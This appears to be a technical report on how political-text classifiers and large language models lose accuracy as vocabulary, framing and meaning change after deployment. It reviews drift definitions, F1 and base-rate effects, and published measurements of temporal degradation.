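# Monitoring language systems as political discourse changes: vocabulary, framing and pragmatic drift after deployment

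## What is cultural drift, and how does it differ from statistical drift?

Cultural drift is change in a community's words, frames, conventions or tactics that alters what a text means or how a reader should label it. It matters for software that processes political text because developers fit the software to the language of one period and then run it on text from later periods. A word that was a neutral description when the developers collected their data can be an insult two years later. The software will still score the word as a description, so its accuracy will fall even though its code hasn't changed.

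Statistical drift, the more familiar idea in machine learning, is a measurable difference between the data used to build a system and the data it now receives. Engineers usually test for it on generic features of the input, such as word frequencies or text length. It overlaps a good deal with cultural drift, and explaining precisely how the two differ requires some definitions first.

### The systems and their tests before launch

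The best-known tool for comment moderation is Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores a short text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which roughly means rudeness that makes people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, put its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day and list the New York Times among its users. The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Lees, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, tested a multilingual version on 1.3 million human-labelled records from live traffic and on public benchmarks. They also tested it on obfuscated spelling, emoji-based hate and "distribution shift", though the shift was to other public datasets and not to later months.

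*Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (Schneider, Steuber and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that place texts on a political scale. The researchers built them from speeches given in the German parliament between October 2017 and September 2024, together with party positions from a voting-advice website, and held back 20% of this material for testing. Their best model reached an F1 score of 0.844. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. They then tested the models on politicians' tweets and on articles from 33 newspapers. This is a demanding check of whether a model carries over to other kinds of writing, but it gives little information about how well the models would work on speeches from 2027.

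Political scientists also code text for research, for example by assigning each statement in a party manifesto to a category in a fixed scheme. The counts become data on party positions. Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, assembled 150,000 human-coded statements from 513 manifestos (2018 to 2025), with 56 possible codes. On a subset of 30,000, the four stronger language models they tested chose the exact code 30.9% to 48.4% of the time and the right broad policy domain 53.1% to 65.4% of the time. A wrong code in the right domain still matters because coding a call for market regulation as incentives for firms, for example, changes the party's measured position.

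Governments have begun to use language models to sort responses to public consultations into themes. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the UK government's tool, Consult, on a live Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six expert reviewers corrected its theme assignments, and the average F1 against their corrections was 0.76. Two human reviewers in an earlier evaluation scored 0.81 against each other, so there was little room for improvement. However, Consult missed new themes that the reviewers spotted, which is a warning about drift. Reviewers marked nearly 800 responses as containing something outside the agreed list of themes, while Consult marked 47. Some of the reviewers' marks were mistakes, or were used as a catch-all for negative responses.

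These are all one-off tests, mostly on text from the same period as the system's training texts. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) object in *No Time Like the Present* that the usual random split into training and test texts assumes a static language, because both sets then cover the same months. A time-ordered split, in which every training text is older than every test text, removes this overlap.

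### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the texts a system flags that should be flagged. Recall is the share of the texts that should be flagged that the system finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is high only when both are high. In an example from Makinson and colleagues, Consult assigns themes A and B to a response and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, so precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

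Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, warns that the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall is also called macro F1, and that the two scores can differ by as much as 0.5. Macro F1 figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers state which formula they used.

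F1 also depends on the base rate, the share of texts that belong to the class, which is a fact about the traffic and not about the system. Write $r$ for recall, $f$ for the share of harmless texts that the system wrongly flags, and $\pi$ for the base rate. Then, rearranging a formula in *Steering LLMs?* (2026),

$$F_1=\frac{2r}{1+r+f\,(1-\pi)/\pi}$$

As $\pi$ falls, the last term in the denominator grows and F1 drops, even if $r$ and $f$ stay exactly where they were. The effect is large. Take a hypothetical moderation classifier with $r=0.8$ and $f=0.05$. On a test set with equal numbers of abusive and clean comments, its F1 is 0.86. At the German newspaper that Justen and colleagues studied, moderators rejected about 6.5% of 256,173 comments, and at that rate the same classifier scores 0.64. If the rejected share then halves, it scores 0.49. (Justen and colleagues balanced the classes in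 their own experiments, as many researchers do.)

Opitz shows that recall stays the same when only the base rate changes. The same holds for $f$, so a team can tell a change in the traffic from a change in the classifier's errors by tracking $r$ and $f$ separately, but not by tracking F1 alone. The alternative in *Steering LLMs?* is a calibrated F1, which fixes the base rate at a chosen value.

### Three ways the data can change

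Let $X$ be a text and $Y$ its correct label. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of meeting a particular text with a particular label, and it factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

In covariate shift, the mix of texts, $P(X)$, changes, but the correct label for any given text, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. In early 2020, comment sections filled with talk of quarantine and social distancing. A comment calling a minister a murderer over the quarantine rules broke the same moderation rules it would have broken a year earlier, but the training data for a 2019 classifier contained no examples like it.

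In base-rate shift, $P(Y)$ changes but the distribution of texts within each class, $P(X\mid Y)$, stays constant. For example, the number of hostile comments might halve after an election, while those still being posted read like the earlier ones.

In concept drift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, so the same text now has a different correct label. Justen and colleagues give two examples, a new hate-speech regulation and a manager's decision to raise the threshold for restricting comments. The correct label can also change under the same rules if the text's meaning changes, as when a harmless campaign slogan becomes a way of taunting refugees.

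The literature uses drift terminology inconsistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution. Many papers call a change in $P(X)$ "virtual drift" and a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ "real drift". Justen and colleagues also count changes in class shares as virtual drift.

The categories also overlap mathematically. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that $P(Y\mid X)$ can change under base-rate shift, and Bayes' rule explains why. Suppose an ambiguous phrase is three times as common in hostile posts as in benign ones. If half of all posts are hostile, a post with the phrase is hostile with probability 3/4. If a tenth are hostile, the probability falls to 1/4, even though people use the phrase the same way. Covariate shift and base-rate shift can also coincide,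 and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) separates them by defining covariate shift to require a change in $P(X\mid Y)$. For political text, the useful sense of concept drift is narrow and covers only changes in the text's meaning or the labelling rule, after allowing for base rates.

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) gives each drift a start and an end. In abrupt drift they coincide, as when a new platform rule takes effect at midnight. In gradual drift the old and new concepts coexist for a while, and a growing share of the data follows the new one. In incremental drift a single concept changes continuously, as when a word for political opponents gets a little harsher each year. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) adds that drift can recur and gives the seasons as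 an example; election campaigns are a political one. Coded language probably spreads through gradual drift. During the transition some people use a phrase innocently and others use it as code, so the text alone has no single correct label.

### Where the idea of cultural drift indicators comes from

In a position paper of May 2026, *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, Zaghouani writes that systems can drift into failure as vocabularies evolve and actors adapt. Zaghouani argues that teams monitoring political deployments need "cultural drift indicators" as well as statistical ones, since small changes in how people frame an issue, or in what they imply, can alter how a text should be read. The paper is conceptual, as Zaghouani acknowledges. It contains a matrix for evaluating systems across cultures, but it doesn't define a drift indicator or offer data showing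 that one would catch a failure that ordinary monitors miss.

The passage names four sources of change, which make a workable scheme. The last column of the table follows from the definitions above. Real cases will often fit more than one row.

| Source | What changes | Political example | Part of $P(X,Y)$ that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | New words appear, or old words take on new meanings | A nickname for a minister's supporters becomes an insult | $P(X)$ for new words, $P(Y\mid X)$ for new meanings |
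| Framing | The aspect of an issue that texts put forward, such as cost, security or fairness | Posts about asylum turn from housing costs to crime | Mostly $P(X)$ |
| Pragmatics | What speakers convey in context, beyond the literal content | Praise for a leader becomes a stock form of sarcasm | Mostly $P(Y\mid X)$ |
| Actor strategy | What people do to get round rules or to reach an in-group | Users replace a banned slur with an innocent-looking word | $P(X)$ first, then $P(Y\mid X)$ for the substitute |

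Only actor strategy is a response to the system itself. An effective filter gives people a reason to write differently, and Lees and colleagues list misspellings, emojis and obfuscation among the common methods of evasion. Some actors also use dog whistles, expressions that have an innocent meaning for the public and a second meaning for an in-group.

Many failures on political text involve no change in discourse. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective's scores reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human-coded incivility in congressional tweets. The tool measured toxicity, while the researchers wanted to measure political incivility, so the mismatch would have existed from the first day. A tool can also change while the texts stay the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or changelogs, and when researchers rescored a fixed set of prompts with a later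 version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. With language models, the order of the instructions can also affect results. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He and Brandt (2026) had models code political events from written definitions, and reversing the order of the definitions changed 21.2% of the predictions on 312 examples. A team that sees its scores change has to rule out causes like these before attributing the change to cultural drift.

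### A term whose frequency stays the same

Suppose a term occurs in 100 of every 1,000 posts, both at launch and a year later. At launch 10 of those 100 uses are hostile, and a year later 70 are. If the classifier scores the term as benign throughout, it misses 10 hostile posts per thousand at launch and 70 a year later, so its overall error rate rises by six percentage points. Charts of the term's frequency and the classifier's outputs would both be flat, because the term is as common as before and the classifier flags the same share of these posts.

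Suppose that 45 of the other 900 posts are hostile and that the classifier labels all 900 correctly. Its accuracy then falls by six points, from 99% to 93%, but its recall on hostile posts falls from 82% to 39% and its F1 from 0.90 to 0.56.

This is concept drift in the narrow sense, since the probability that a post with the term is hostile rose from 0.1 to 0.7. The overall share of hostile posts also rose, from 5.5% to 11.5%, but a base-rate shift alone can't explain the change. It would have left the makeup of hostile posts the same, whereas the share of them containing the term rose from 18% to 61%.

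The example is simpler than real usage. When people start to use a term with hostility, the words around it often change too, so a comparison of whole texts might detect part of the shift. It is hard to say in general how much, because only 60 posts in every thousand in the example have changed character, and the comparison also picks up unrelated changes in the other 940, such as discussion of a budget or a football tournament.

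### Does the contrast hold up?

Taken literally, cultural drift is a kind of statistical drift. A shift in framing changes the distribution of frames, and a fashion for sarcasm changes the distribution of speech acts. Some cultural change shows up even in generic features of text. *Comment-level Topic Drift Analysis in the Reddit Corpus* (2026) covers 12.7 billion comments from 2006 to 2022, each converted to a position in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Topics in politics, social identity and religion moved strongly in particular directions, while sports and music stayed in place. Ordinary statistics can therefore detect some cultural change. The result is much weaker support for using such movement as an alarm, because a topic's movement doesn't show which texts changed their correct label, or whether any did.

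Statistical drift can also be large and have nothing to do with culture. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed join between database tables that fills a customer's activity record with zeros. A similar failure in a text system would be a software update that strips emojis from posts before they reach the classifier.

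A cultural drift indicator differs from other drift statistics in its features, which are chosen for their bearing on meaning. Lu and colleagues warn that drift may fall outside the features under test, as it does with the made-up term. Counting the term does not detect the change, but recording whether each use is mocking, or which community its author belongs to, may reveal it as a change in the distribution of inputs. The same event can therefore be concept drift relative to a thin description of the posts and covariate shift relative to a richer one. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* lists drift in confounders among the changes in $P(Y\mid X)$, and the author's community is a plausible confounder because it influences both which words people choose and what they mean by them. Perspective scores text without information about the sender, target or conversation, so for that tool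 a change in who uses a phrase can only appear as a change in the correct label.

Such features take work to obtain, because someone has to decide that mockery or authorship matters and then measure it with human readers or with another classifier, which can itself go out of date. The direct alternative is to measure $P(Y\mid X)$, but *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* notes that this typically takes labelled data. Leest and colleagues point out that in many deployments labels arrive late or never, and that the input statistics engineers use instead correlate only weakly with losses in performance. Their examples include loan defaults and cancelled subscriptions, where an event eventually settles the label. No such event settles whether a post was a dog whistle. Its label is an informed person's reading on a particular date, and another informed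 person may well disagree.

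## How much accuracy have political text classifiers lost over time?

Measured losses range from almost nothing to more than 35 points of F1 (a point is 0.01) over five or six years, and they depend heavily on the task. Measuring them requires correct labels for several years of text, and most researchers have used labels taken from records, such as the party of the politician who wrote a tweet or the forum where a comment appeared. These labels are reliable, but experiments that use them mostly capture changes in how groups write and show less about texts whose correct label has changed. The main exception is comment moderation, where the labels are human judgements.

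The experiments date from 2018 to 2022. They used models that developers train on labelled examples, from logistic regression to early language models such as BERT and GPT-2. (Models that classify text from written instructions are a separate case, which the next section covers.)

### Party, publisher, frame and star rating

The widest comparison is in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021). Temporal misalignment is a gap in time between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. Luu and colleagues took GPT-2, which OpenAI had pretrained to predict the next word in a large collection of web text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on labelled examples from one period at a time. For each test period, they compared versions fine-tuned on the same amount of data from different periods.

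Four of their eight tasks are enough to show the spread. The scores are macro F1 on a 0–100 scale, and the last column is explained below.

| Task | Test period | Score with old labels | Score with labels from the test period | Loss | TD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a US politician, from one tweet | 2020 | 48.4 (2015) | 78.0 | 29.6 | 7.72 |
| Publisher of a news article (three outlets) | 2015–16 | 52.4 (2009–10) | 88.2 | 35.8 | 5.46 |
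| Main frame of a news article (15 frames) | 2015–16 | 26.0 (2009–10) | 33.4 | 7.4 | 0.98 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 2019 | 58.3 (2013) | 58.3 | 0.0 | 0.26 |

The temporal degradation (TD) score is roughly the number of points a task loses per year of misalignment. Write $S_{t'\to t}$ for the score of a model trained on period $t'$ and tested on period $t$. The loss from misalignment is then

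$$L=S_{t\to t}-S_{t'\to t}$$

Luu and colleagues define a signed difference, $D$, which equals $L$ when the training data is newer than the test data and $-L$ when it is older. If losses grow steadily with the time between training and test data in both directions, the values of $D$ lie on one rising line that passes through zero where the two periods match. The slope of the best-fitting line is the TD score for a test period, and the average slope over all test periods is the TD score for the task.

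For tweets from 2020, $D$ is −29.6 when the model is trained on 2015 tweets and 0 when it is trained on 2020 tweets, which gives a slope of 29.6/5, or 5.9 points a year. For tweets from 2015, a model trained on 2020 tweets scores 45.8 and one trained on 2015 tweets scores 91.4, which gives a slope of 9.1. The two slopes average 7.5, close to the published 7.72, which also uses the years in between.

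TD also includes results from models that classify text older than their training data. Those results matter to historians, but a deployed system classifies newer text. On newer text, performance falls by 5.9 points a year between the two endpoints for party affiliation and by 6.0 for publisher classification, so the two tasks decline at about the same rate despite their different TD scores.

The low TD score for frames is also weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because the classifier scores only 33.4 with fresh labels and so has few points to lose. Its loss of 7.4 points is 22% of that score, compared with 38% for party affiliation.

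### What lies behind the 29.6 points

A model trained on 2015 tweets scored 91.4 on tweets from its own year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020. Only 29.6 points of this 43-point fall come from the older training data. The other 13.4 arose because the 2020 tweets were harder to classify, since even a model trained on tweets from that year scored only 78.0 on them.

Not all of the 29.6-point loss comes from changes in language. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the ratio had reversed by 2020, so a model trained on the earlier tweets tends to label ambiguous tweets Republican when most are now Democratic. A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for about five points. If a classifier suited to 2020 finds 90% of the Democratic tweets and 67% of the Republican ones, and there are two Democratic tweets to each Republican one, its macro F1 is 0.79,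 close to the real score. An equally skilled classifier that favours the Republican label would have the two percentages swapped and score 0.74.

The change of party in power is probably a bigger cause, although Luu and colleagues didn't test it. Tweets attacking the president usually came from Republicans in 2015, under Barack Obama, and from Democrats in 2020, under Donald Trump. A classifier that had learned to link such attacks with Republicans would consistently mislabel them in 2020. The actual score of 48.4 is about what random guessing would achieve at a two-to-one ratio (48.6), so what the model learned from 2015 was close to useless by 2020.

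There are also more mundane explanations. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, and Agarwal and Nenkova point out in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* that later tweets are longer and name more people and places. Elections also replace some of the politicians. If the same people wrote tweets in both the 2020 training and test sets, the model trained on 2020 tweets could have learned their personal habits.

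Performance on the publisher task fell by about 36 points in six years solely because the kind of text that each outlet published changed. Class ratios can't explain the drop, because the researchers sampled equal numbers of articles from Fox News, the New York Times and the Washington Post in each period. The correct label for an article didn't change either.

### Newspaper comments before and during the pandemic

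Comment moderation is closer to a real deployment. Justen and colleagues trained two classifiers on equal numbers of comments from a German newspaper and tested both on the same comments from November 2019 to June 2020. They trained the first only on comments from before the test period, as in a time-ordered split. They trained the second, the control, on comments from the whole period from November 2018 to June 2020, as in a random split, excluding the test comments. The time-ordered classifier had an overall F1 of 0.590 and the control 0.632, so a team relying on a random split would have overestimated its classifier's F1 by about 0.04.

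The monthly figures vary much more.

| Test month | Control | Time-ordered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.672 | 0.621 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.636 | 0.593 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.617 | 0.532 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.624 | 0.537 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

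The gap averaged under four points before March and almost ten points from March onwards. The pandemic is the obvious cause. The word "corona" appeared about 3,000 times in the March and April comments but never in the older training data. Other political events also introduced new words. In January and February these included "Kemmerich", the name of a state premier elected with far-right votes, and "Hanau", the site of a racist mass shooting.

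The control also declined, from 0.693 to 0.572. This is two-thirds of the time-ordered classifier's fall, so most of that fall can't be attributed to training data that stopped in 2019. One reason for the control's decline is that some months were harder to classify. Justen and colleagues suggest another is that the control was also partly out of date, since only about a third of its training comments came from the test period.

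A third possibility is that the mix of classes changed. The researchers balanced accepted and rejected comments across the whole dataset, but the share of rejected comments could still vary from month to month. Recall, averaged over the two classes, fell from 0.693 to 0.666 for the control and from 0.661 to 0.605 for the time-ordered classifier, far less than F1 did. This would fit a change in the mix. The gap between the classifiers within a month is safer evidence than the decline across months, because both were tested on the same comments.

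In a second experiment, they cut the data into five blocks of four months each and trained a classifier on each block. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 when they tested a classifier on a later block, but hardly at all when they tested it on an earlier one. They attribute this to news building on older news, so that later comments still contain much of the earlier vocabulary.

### When F1 falls and the classifier hasn't got worse

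Justen and colleagues knew of only one earlier measurement for abusive language, which used Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. Two classifiers trained on tweets from 2015 to 2017 were tested on a new set each month from September 2018 to February 2019. Over those six months, the F1 score of an Italian version of BERT fell by 0.227, and that of a support vector machine, an older and simpler method, fell by 0.284. Justen and colleagues say this drop would severely cripple the models in practice.

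Those figures are for F1 on the hateful class alone. Macro F1 fell less than half as much, by 0.093 and 0.123. More importantly, the annotators labelled 32.5% of the September tweets as hateful but only 8.6% of the February ones, and a lower base rate reduces F1 by itself.

The two effects can be separated using the published precision and recall. Over the six months, the BERT model's recall rose from 0.535 to 0.707, but its false alarms also rose, from about 17% of harmless tweets to about 24%. If both rates had stayed at their September values, the fall in the base rate alone would have lowered F1 to 0.32 by February, close to the actual score of 0.33. Almost all of the loss therefore came from hateful tweets becoming rarer, and the classifier's ability to tell the classes apart had not clearly declined.

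It is uncertain whether hate speech really became so much rarer. The researchers suspected that the annotators had become less consistent because the examples in their guidelines came from earlier years. If so, the labelling had changed as well as the tweets.

The experiment does include a fairer test of old training data. On the February tweets, a BERT model trained on about 10,000 tweets from the previous five months had a macro F1 of 0.679, compared with 0.587 for one trained on 11,000 older tweets. However, while the newer model wrongly flagged only about 9% of harmless tweets instead of 24%, it also found only 54% of the hateful ones instead of 71%. A team could have made much the same trade-off without any new labels by raising the older model's threshold.

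### From decades to months

Huang and Paul (2018), in *Examining Temporality in Document Classification*, covered the longest span. They trained logistic regression models to tell whether a sentence came from a Republican or Democratic party platform, using platforms from 1948 to 2016 divided into six periods. On platforms from 2008–16, a model trained on the same years had an F1 of 0.819. F1 was 0.674 for a model trained on 1996–2004, 0.606 for 1984–92 and 0.435 for 1948–56. The largest drops in their results were about 40 points.

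A two-party classifier that scores below 0.5 does worse than a coin toss, as one would expect if some words had moved from one party to the other. Huang and Paul note that the parties' positions changed substantially over these decades. Adding older data didn't help, since training on all the platforms before 2008 gave an F1 of 0.661 on the last group, about the same as training on the 1996–2004 platforms alone.

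*Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification* (Röttger and Pierrehumbert, 2021) examined political text month by month. The task was to identify which of five political Reddit forums a comment came from. The forums ranged from one for Trump supporters to one for a left-wing podcast. Röttger and Pierrehumbert collected 25,000 comments for each of the 36 months from March 2017 to February 2020. Each month had equal numbers from each forum, so changes in the forums' shares of comments could not affect the results. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on each month separately and compared each resulting model with a control trained on the same number of comments drawn from all 36 months.

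The losses were modest. On comments from December 2019, the model trained on data from April 2017 scored 8.3% below the control, and the model trained on data from December 2019 scored 3.0% above it. The control's average macro F1 was 43.2 (on a scale of 0 to 100, where guessing gives 20), so the gap between the two models is about five points over 32 months.

They also found that a model tested on its own month beat the control by 5.1% on average, but a model tested on the next month beat it by only 1.1%. Presumably much of the same-month advantage came from arguments about the same events appearing in both the training and the test comments. This affects how to read all the comparisons with fresh labels. The score of 78.0 for party affiliation in 2020, for example, is probably inflated in a similar way. A deployed system can't have labels for tweets that politicians haven't written yet,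 so regular retraining would likely recover less than the full 29.6 points.

Huang and Paul found a similar pattern in news articles. Their classifier for whether an article concerned the US economy had an F1 of around 0.9 on articles from its training period and between 0.75 and 0.83 on articles from other periods, and the distance in time made little difference. Gradual change in language would have produced a gradual decline. The gap may instead arise because a random test sample from the training period is likely to include other reports of the events covered in the training data.

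### New text or new labels

Continuing a model's pretraining on recent text, without updating the old labelled examples, has had discouraging results as a way to keep the model current on political text. Teams might try this because raw text is easier to obtain than labels.

When Luu and colleagues continued pretraining on 2020 tweets, the score of a party classifier trained on 2015 labels rose from 48.4 to 50.8. Training on 2020 labels instead raised it to 78.0, and adding the extra pretraining brought it only to 78.3. In the publisher task, pretraining on recent text raised the old model's score from 52.4 to 53.5, while training on recent labels raised it to 88.2. In the frame task, pretraining on old news articles helped slightly more than pretraining on recent ones (31.8 against 30.0, from a base of 26.0), so the benefit came from seeing news articles and not from their date.

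The one clear exception among the eight tasks was sorting research abstracts between two AI conferences. There, continued pretraining on recent text raised the old model's score from 72.0 to 86.0, about the same as training on new labels (85.0). Continued pretraining can evidently work when the new text contains the right information.

Röttger and Pierrehumbert offer the best account of why further pretraining on recent text usually doesn't improve classification. They continued BERT's pretraining on a million Reddit news comments per month, which made the model better at predicting words in political comments from the same month. The improvement was concentrated in names from the news, such as Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh and dismissed secretary of state Rex Tillerson. But about two-thirds of the most improved word fragments appeared in more than one of the five political forums.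 Knowing who Tillerson is doesn't help to tell the forums apart, because all of them discussed him. The forums differed in their attitude to him. One user in a broadly liberal forum expressed sympathy for him, while a user in the Trump forum insulted him as a globalist.

Pretraining on news comments from the test month, rather than from all months, barely improved forum classification. With 20,000 labelled comments from the test month, macro F1 was 46.12, compared with 46.02 after pretraining on all months.

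Another inexpensive method is self-labelling, in which the old model labels recent text and a new model trains on the result. Agarwal and Nenkova found that it helped consistently, and for finding names in tweets it worked better than human labels. It helped much less with sorting New York Times articles into sections, the task where fresh human labels mattered most. With RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, the average gain on that task over the oldest training data was 1.0 point with self-labelling and 5.8 with human labels. Self-labelling is also limited under concept drift in the narrow sense. If a slogan has become an insult, the old model will label the new uses as harmless, and the new model will learn the mistake.

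### The case that pretrained models hold up

Agarwal and Nenkova disagree most strongly with the general view that classifiers lose accuracy over time. They argue that many studies confuse whether a given model gets worse as time passes (deterioration) with whether newer training data would give better results on a given test period (adaptation). A study with a single fixed test period can measure only adaptation.

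They tested both on four English tasks: finding names in tweets, restoring capital letters, rating product reviews as positive or negative, and sorting newspaper articles into sections. Newer labels generally helped, though the gains for capital letters were tiny. Deterioration was much less common. A RoBERTa model trained on tweets from 2014 scored 67.5 at finding names in tweets from 2015 and 77.8 in tweets from 2019. Scores for rating product reviews also rose. The clear exception was sorting newspaper articles, where a model trained on articles from 1987–89 fell from 84.2 on the next three years to 78.2 on 2002–04.

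Pretraining seems to prevent much of the loss. When Agarwal and Nenkova trained networks from random starting values, most of the declines were larger than with pretrained models and were statistically significant. The newspaper classifier's score fell from 59.7 to 48.0, and the score of the one for names fell from 21.8 to 10.1. Pretraining data include many words that the labelled examples lack, and a pretrained model can treat a new word like the familiar ones it resembles.

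Their distinction is useful, but their measure of deterioration has the opposite weakness to a fixed test period, since a model's score can rise because the later test is easier. On the 2019 tweets, all five RoBERTa models scored between 77.8 and 80.0, and the one trained on 2018 tweets scored highest. The 2014 model was therefore slightly out of date even while its score was rising. On their definitions, the party classifier's fall of 43 points, which someone running the 2015 model would have experienced, is deterioration. The 29.6 points are the room for adaptation, which is the figure needed to decide whether to pay for new labels.

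It is doubtful how far the result applies to political text, since none of the four tasks is political. Agarwal and Nenkova also chose tasks in which the correct answer doesn't depend on the date, which excludes the effects of changes in meaning or in moderation rules. That choice can't fully explain the difference, though, because a tweet's party and an article's publisher don't depend on the date either. Pretraining can't fully explain it either, because GPT-2 was also pretrained.

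A more likely explanation is that the patterns a classifier has to learn change faster for some tasks than for others. When Luu and colleagues had GPT-2 decide whether a name in a tweet referred to a person, a place or an organisation, the TD score was 0.96. For party affiliation, on the same platform and over nearly the same years, it was 7.72. The grammar around a person's name changes slowly, but a single election can change which party talks about that person and in what tone. If this explanation is right, the tasks most at risk are those in which the label depends on who is speaking or which side they are on, and much political text classification is of this kind.

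### Estimating the loss before it happens

Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, asked whether a team with labels for only one year could predict how long its classifier would stay accurate. One of their three datasets is political. It contains 288,000 tweets about gender equality from 2014 to 2019, each labelled as supporting or opposing it based on hashtags. They kept the split between the two classes at 77% to 23% in every year. The best model, based on BERT, lost more than 10% of its performance on tweets five years newer than its training data. That result comes from a single pair of years, 2014 and 2019, because no others are that far apart. On book reviews, by contrast, performance held steady on data up to 18 years newer.

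Alkhalifa and colleagues then compared four measures of vocabulary that need no labels. They recommend the familiarity score. If $U$ is the set of words in the training data and $V$ the set of words in the new data, then

$$\text{familiarity}=\frac{|U\cap V|}{|V\setminus U|}$$

The score is the number of known words in the new data divided by the number of unknown ones. If 8,000 of 10,000 distinct words are known, the score is 4, and if 6,000 are known, it is 1.5. Its correlation with classifier performance was 0.54 for the gender-equality tweets, 0.49 for general sentiment on Twitter and 0.58 for book reviews. Another measure, the share of all distinct words that the two sets have in common, correlated more strongly with performance on the gender-equality tweets (0.73) but less strongly on general sentiment (0.29). Luu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between word overlap and performance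 for party affiliation.

These correlations are high enough to forecast roughly which datasets will have the largest drops in performance, but not to estimate how many points a classifier has lost, because a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variation in performance. Part of the relationship may also be indirect, since vocabulary and accuracy both change over time whether or not new words cause the errors. Vocabulary measures also register only new words, so the familiarity score doesn't change when an old word becomes an insult.

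## Do large language models lose accuracy in the same way?

Large language models (LLMs) probably don't lose accuracy in quite the same way, but few researchers have measured this. The classifiers in the previous section learned their task from labelled examples of one period, and some of what they learned, such as which party attacks the president, went out of date. A team that uses an LLM such as OpenAI's GPT-4o usually skips that training. It describes the task in a prompt, for example by asking whether a comment is toxic or respectful, and relies on the model's general training. The system then has no task labels to go out of date, but other parts of it still can.

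The model's training text stops at a knowledge cutoff, so it lacks later words and events. The prompt contains a policy (the definitions and rules for each label) that someone wrote on a particular day. Many systems also use retrieval, which searches a store of documents or labelled examples for items similar to the incoming text and adds them to the prompt. If another company hosts the model, that company can alter or replace it, which may change the labels even when the incoming texts, the prompt and the team's own code stay the same.

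### Where a model's knowledge stops

Developers usually announce a single cutoff date, but a model's knowledge can become sparse well before it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. Nobody could have reliably answered these questions, such as the date of an actor's death, before the event. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and an algorithm then searched for dates at which the average grade dropped abruptly.

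The accuracy of xAI's Grok-4 dropped for events from late 2024 onward, consistent with its declared cutoff of November 2024. When asked directly for its cutoff, the model output November 2023. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops. Its average grade was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards, although its declared cutoff was January 2025. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped for events from September 2023 onward, ten months before its declared cutoff.

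The models also behaved differently after the last drop. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about later events, but GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and mostly gave wrong answers to the rest. A political classifier that has to pick from a fixed list of labels can't decline, so nobody can tell from its output that a post refers to something too recent for the model.

Questions about events don't test whether a model understands new words, which matters more for moderation. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, tested this for Korean. They collected 4,271 new words, estimated the year in which each first appeared, and tested 21 models with cutoffs from 2021 to early 2026. These are the averages for the 13 proprietary models:

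| Task | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word, given the word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| Define the word, given one sentence that uses it | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Choose the right word for a gap in a sentence, from four options | 91.1% | 83.3% |

The cutoff has a large effect on how well models define words and a much smaller effect on how well they choose a word that fits. It is unclear which of these tasks is closer to classification. A model can often recognise a hostile sentence when one of its words is unfamiliar, but if only that word makes the sentence hostile, the model needs something like a definition of it.

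Recent models can define more words than earlier ones, but they still do worse on words that appeared after their training cutoff. GPT-5.6, with a cutoff of February 2026, defined 57.5% of the words from before its cutoff and 19.5% of the later ones. Kim and colleagues compared five models year by year and found that each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year, presumably because little text had used them by then. A system's vocabulary may therefore already be out of date at launch.

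Most of the Korean words are not political, and Kim and colleagues left out old words with new meanings because changes of meaning are hard to date. *CNeo-Bench* (2026), a set of 4,759 Chinese neologisms, does include such words. The best model defined 67.7% of the whole set, but the paper does not split this result by training cutoff.

### Twenty models on Reddit comments from 2017 to 2022

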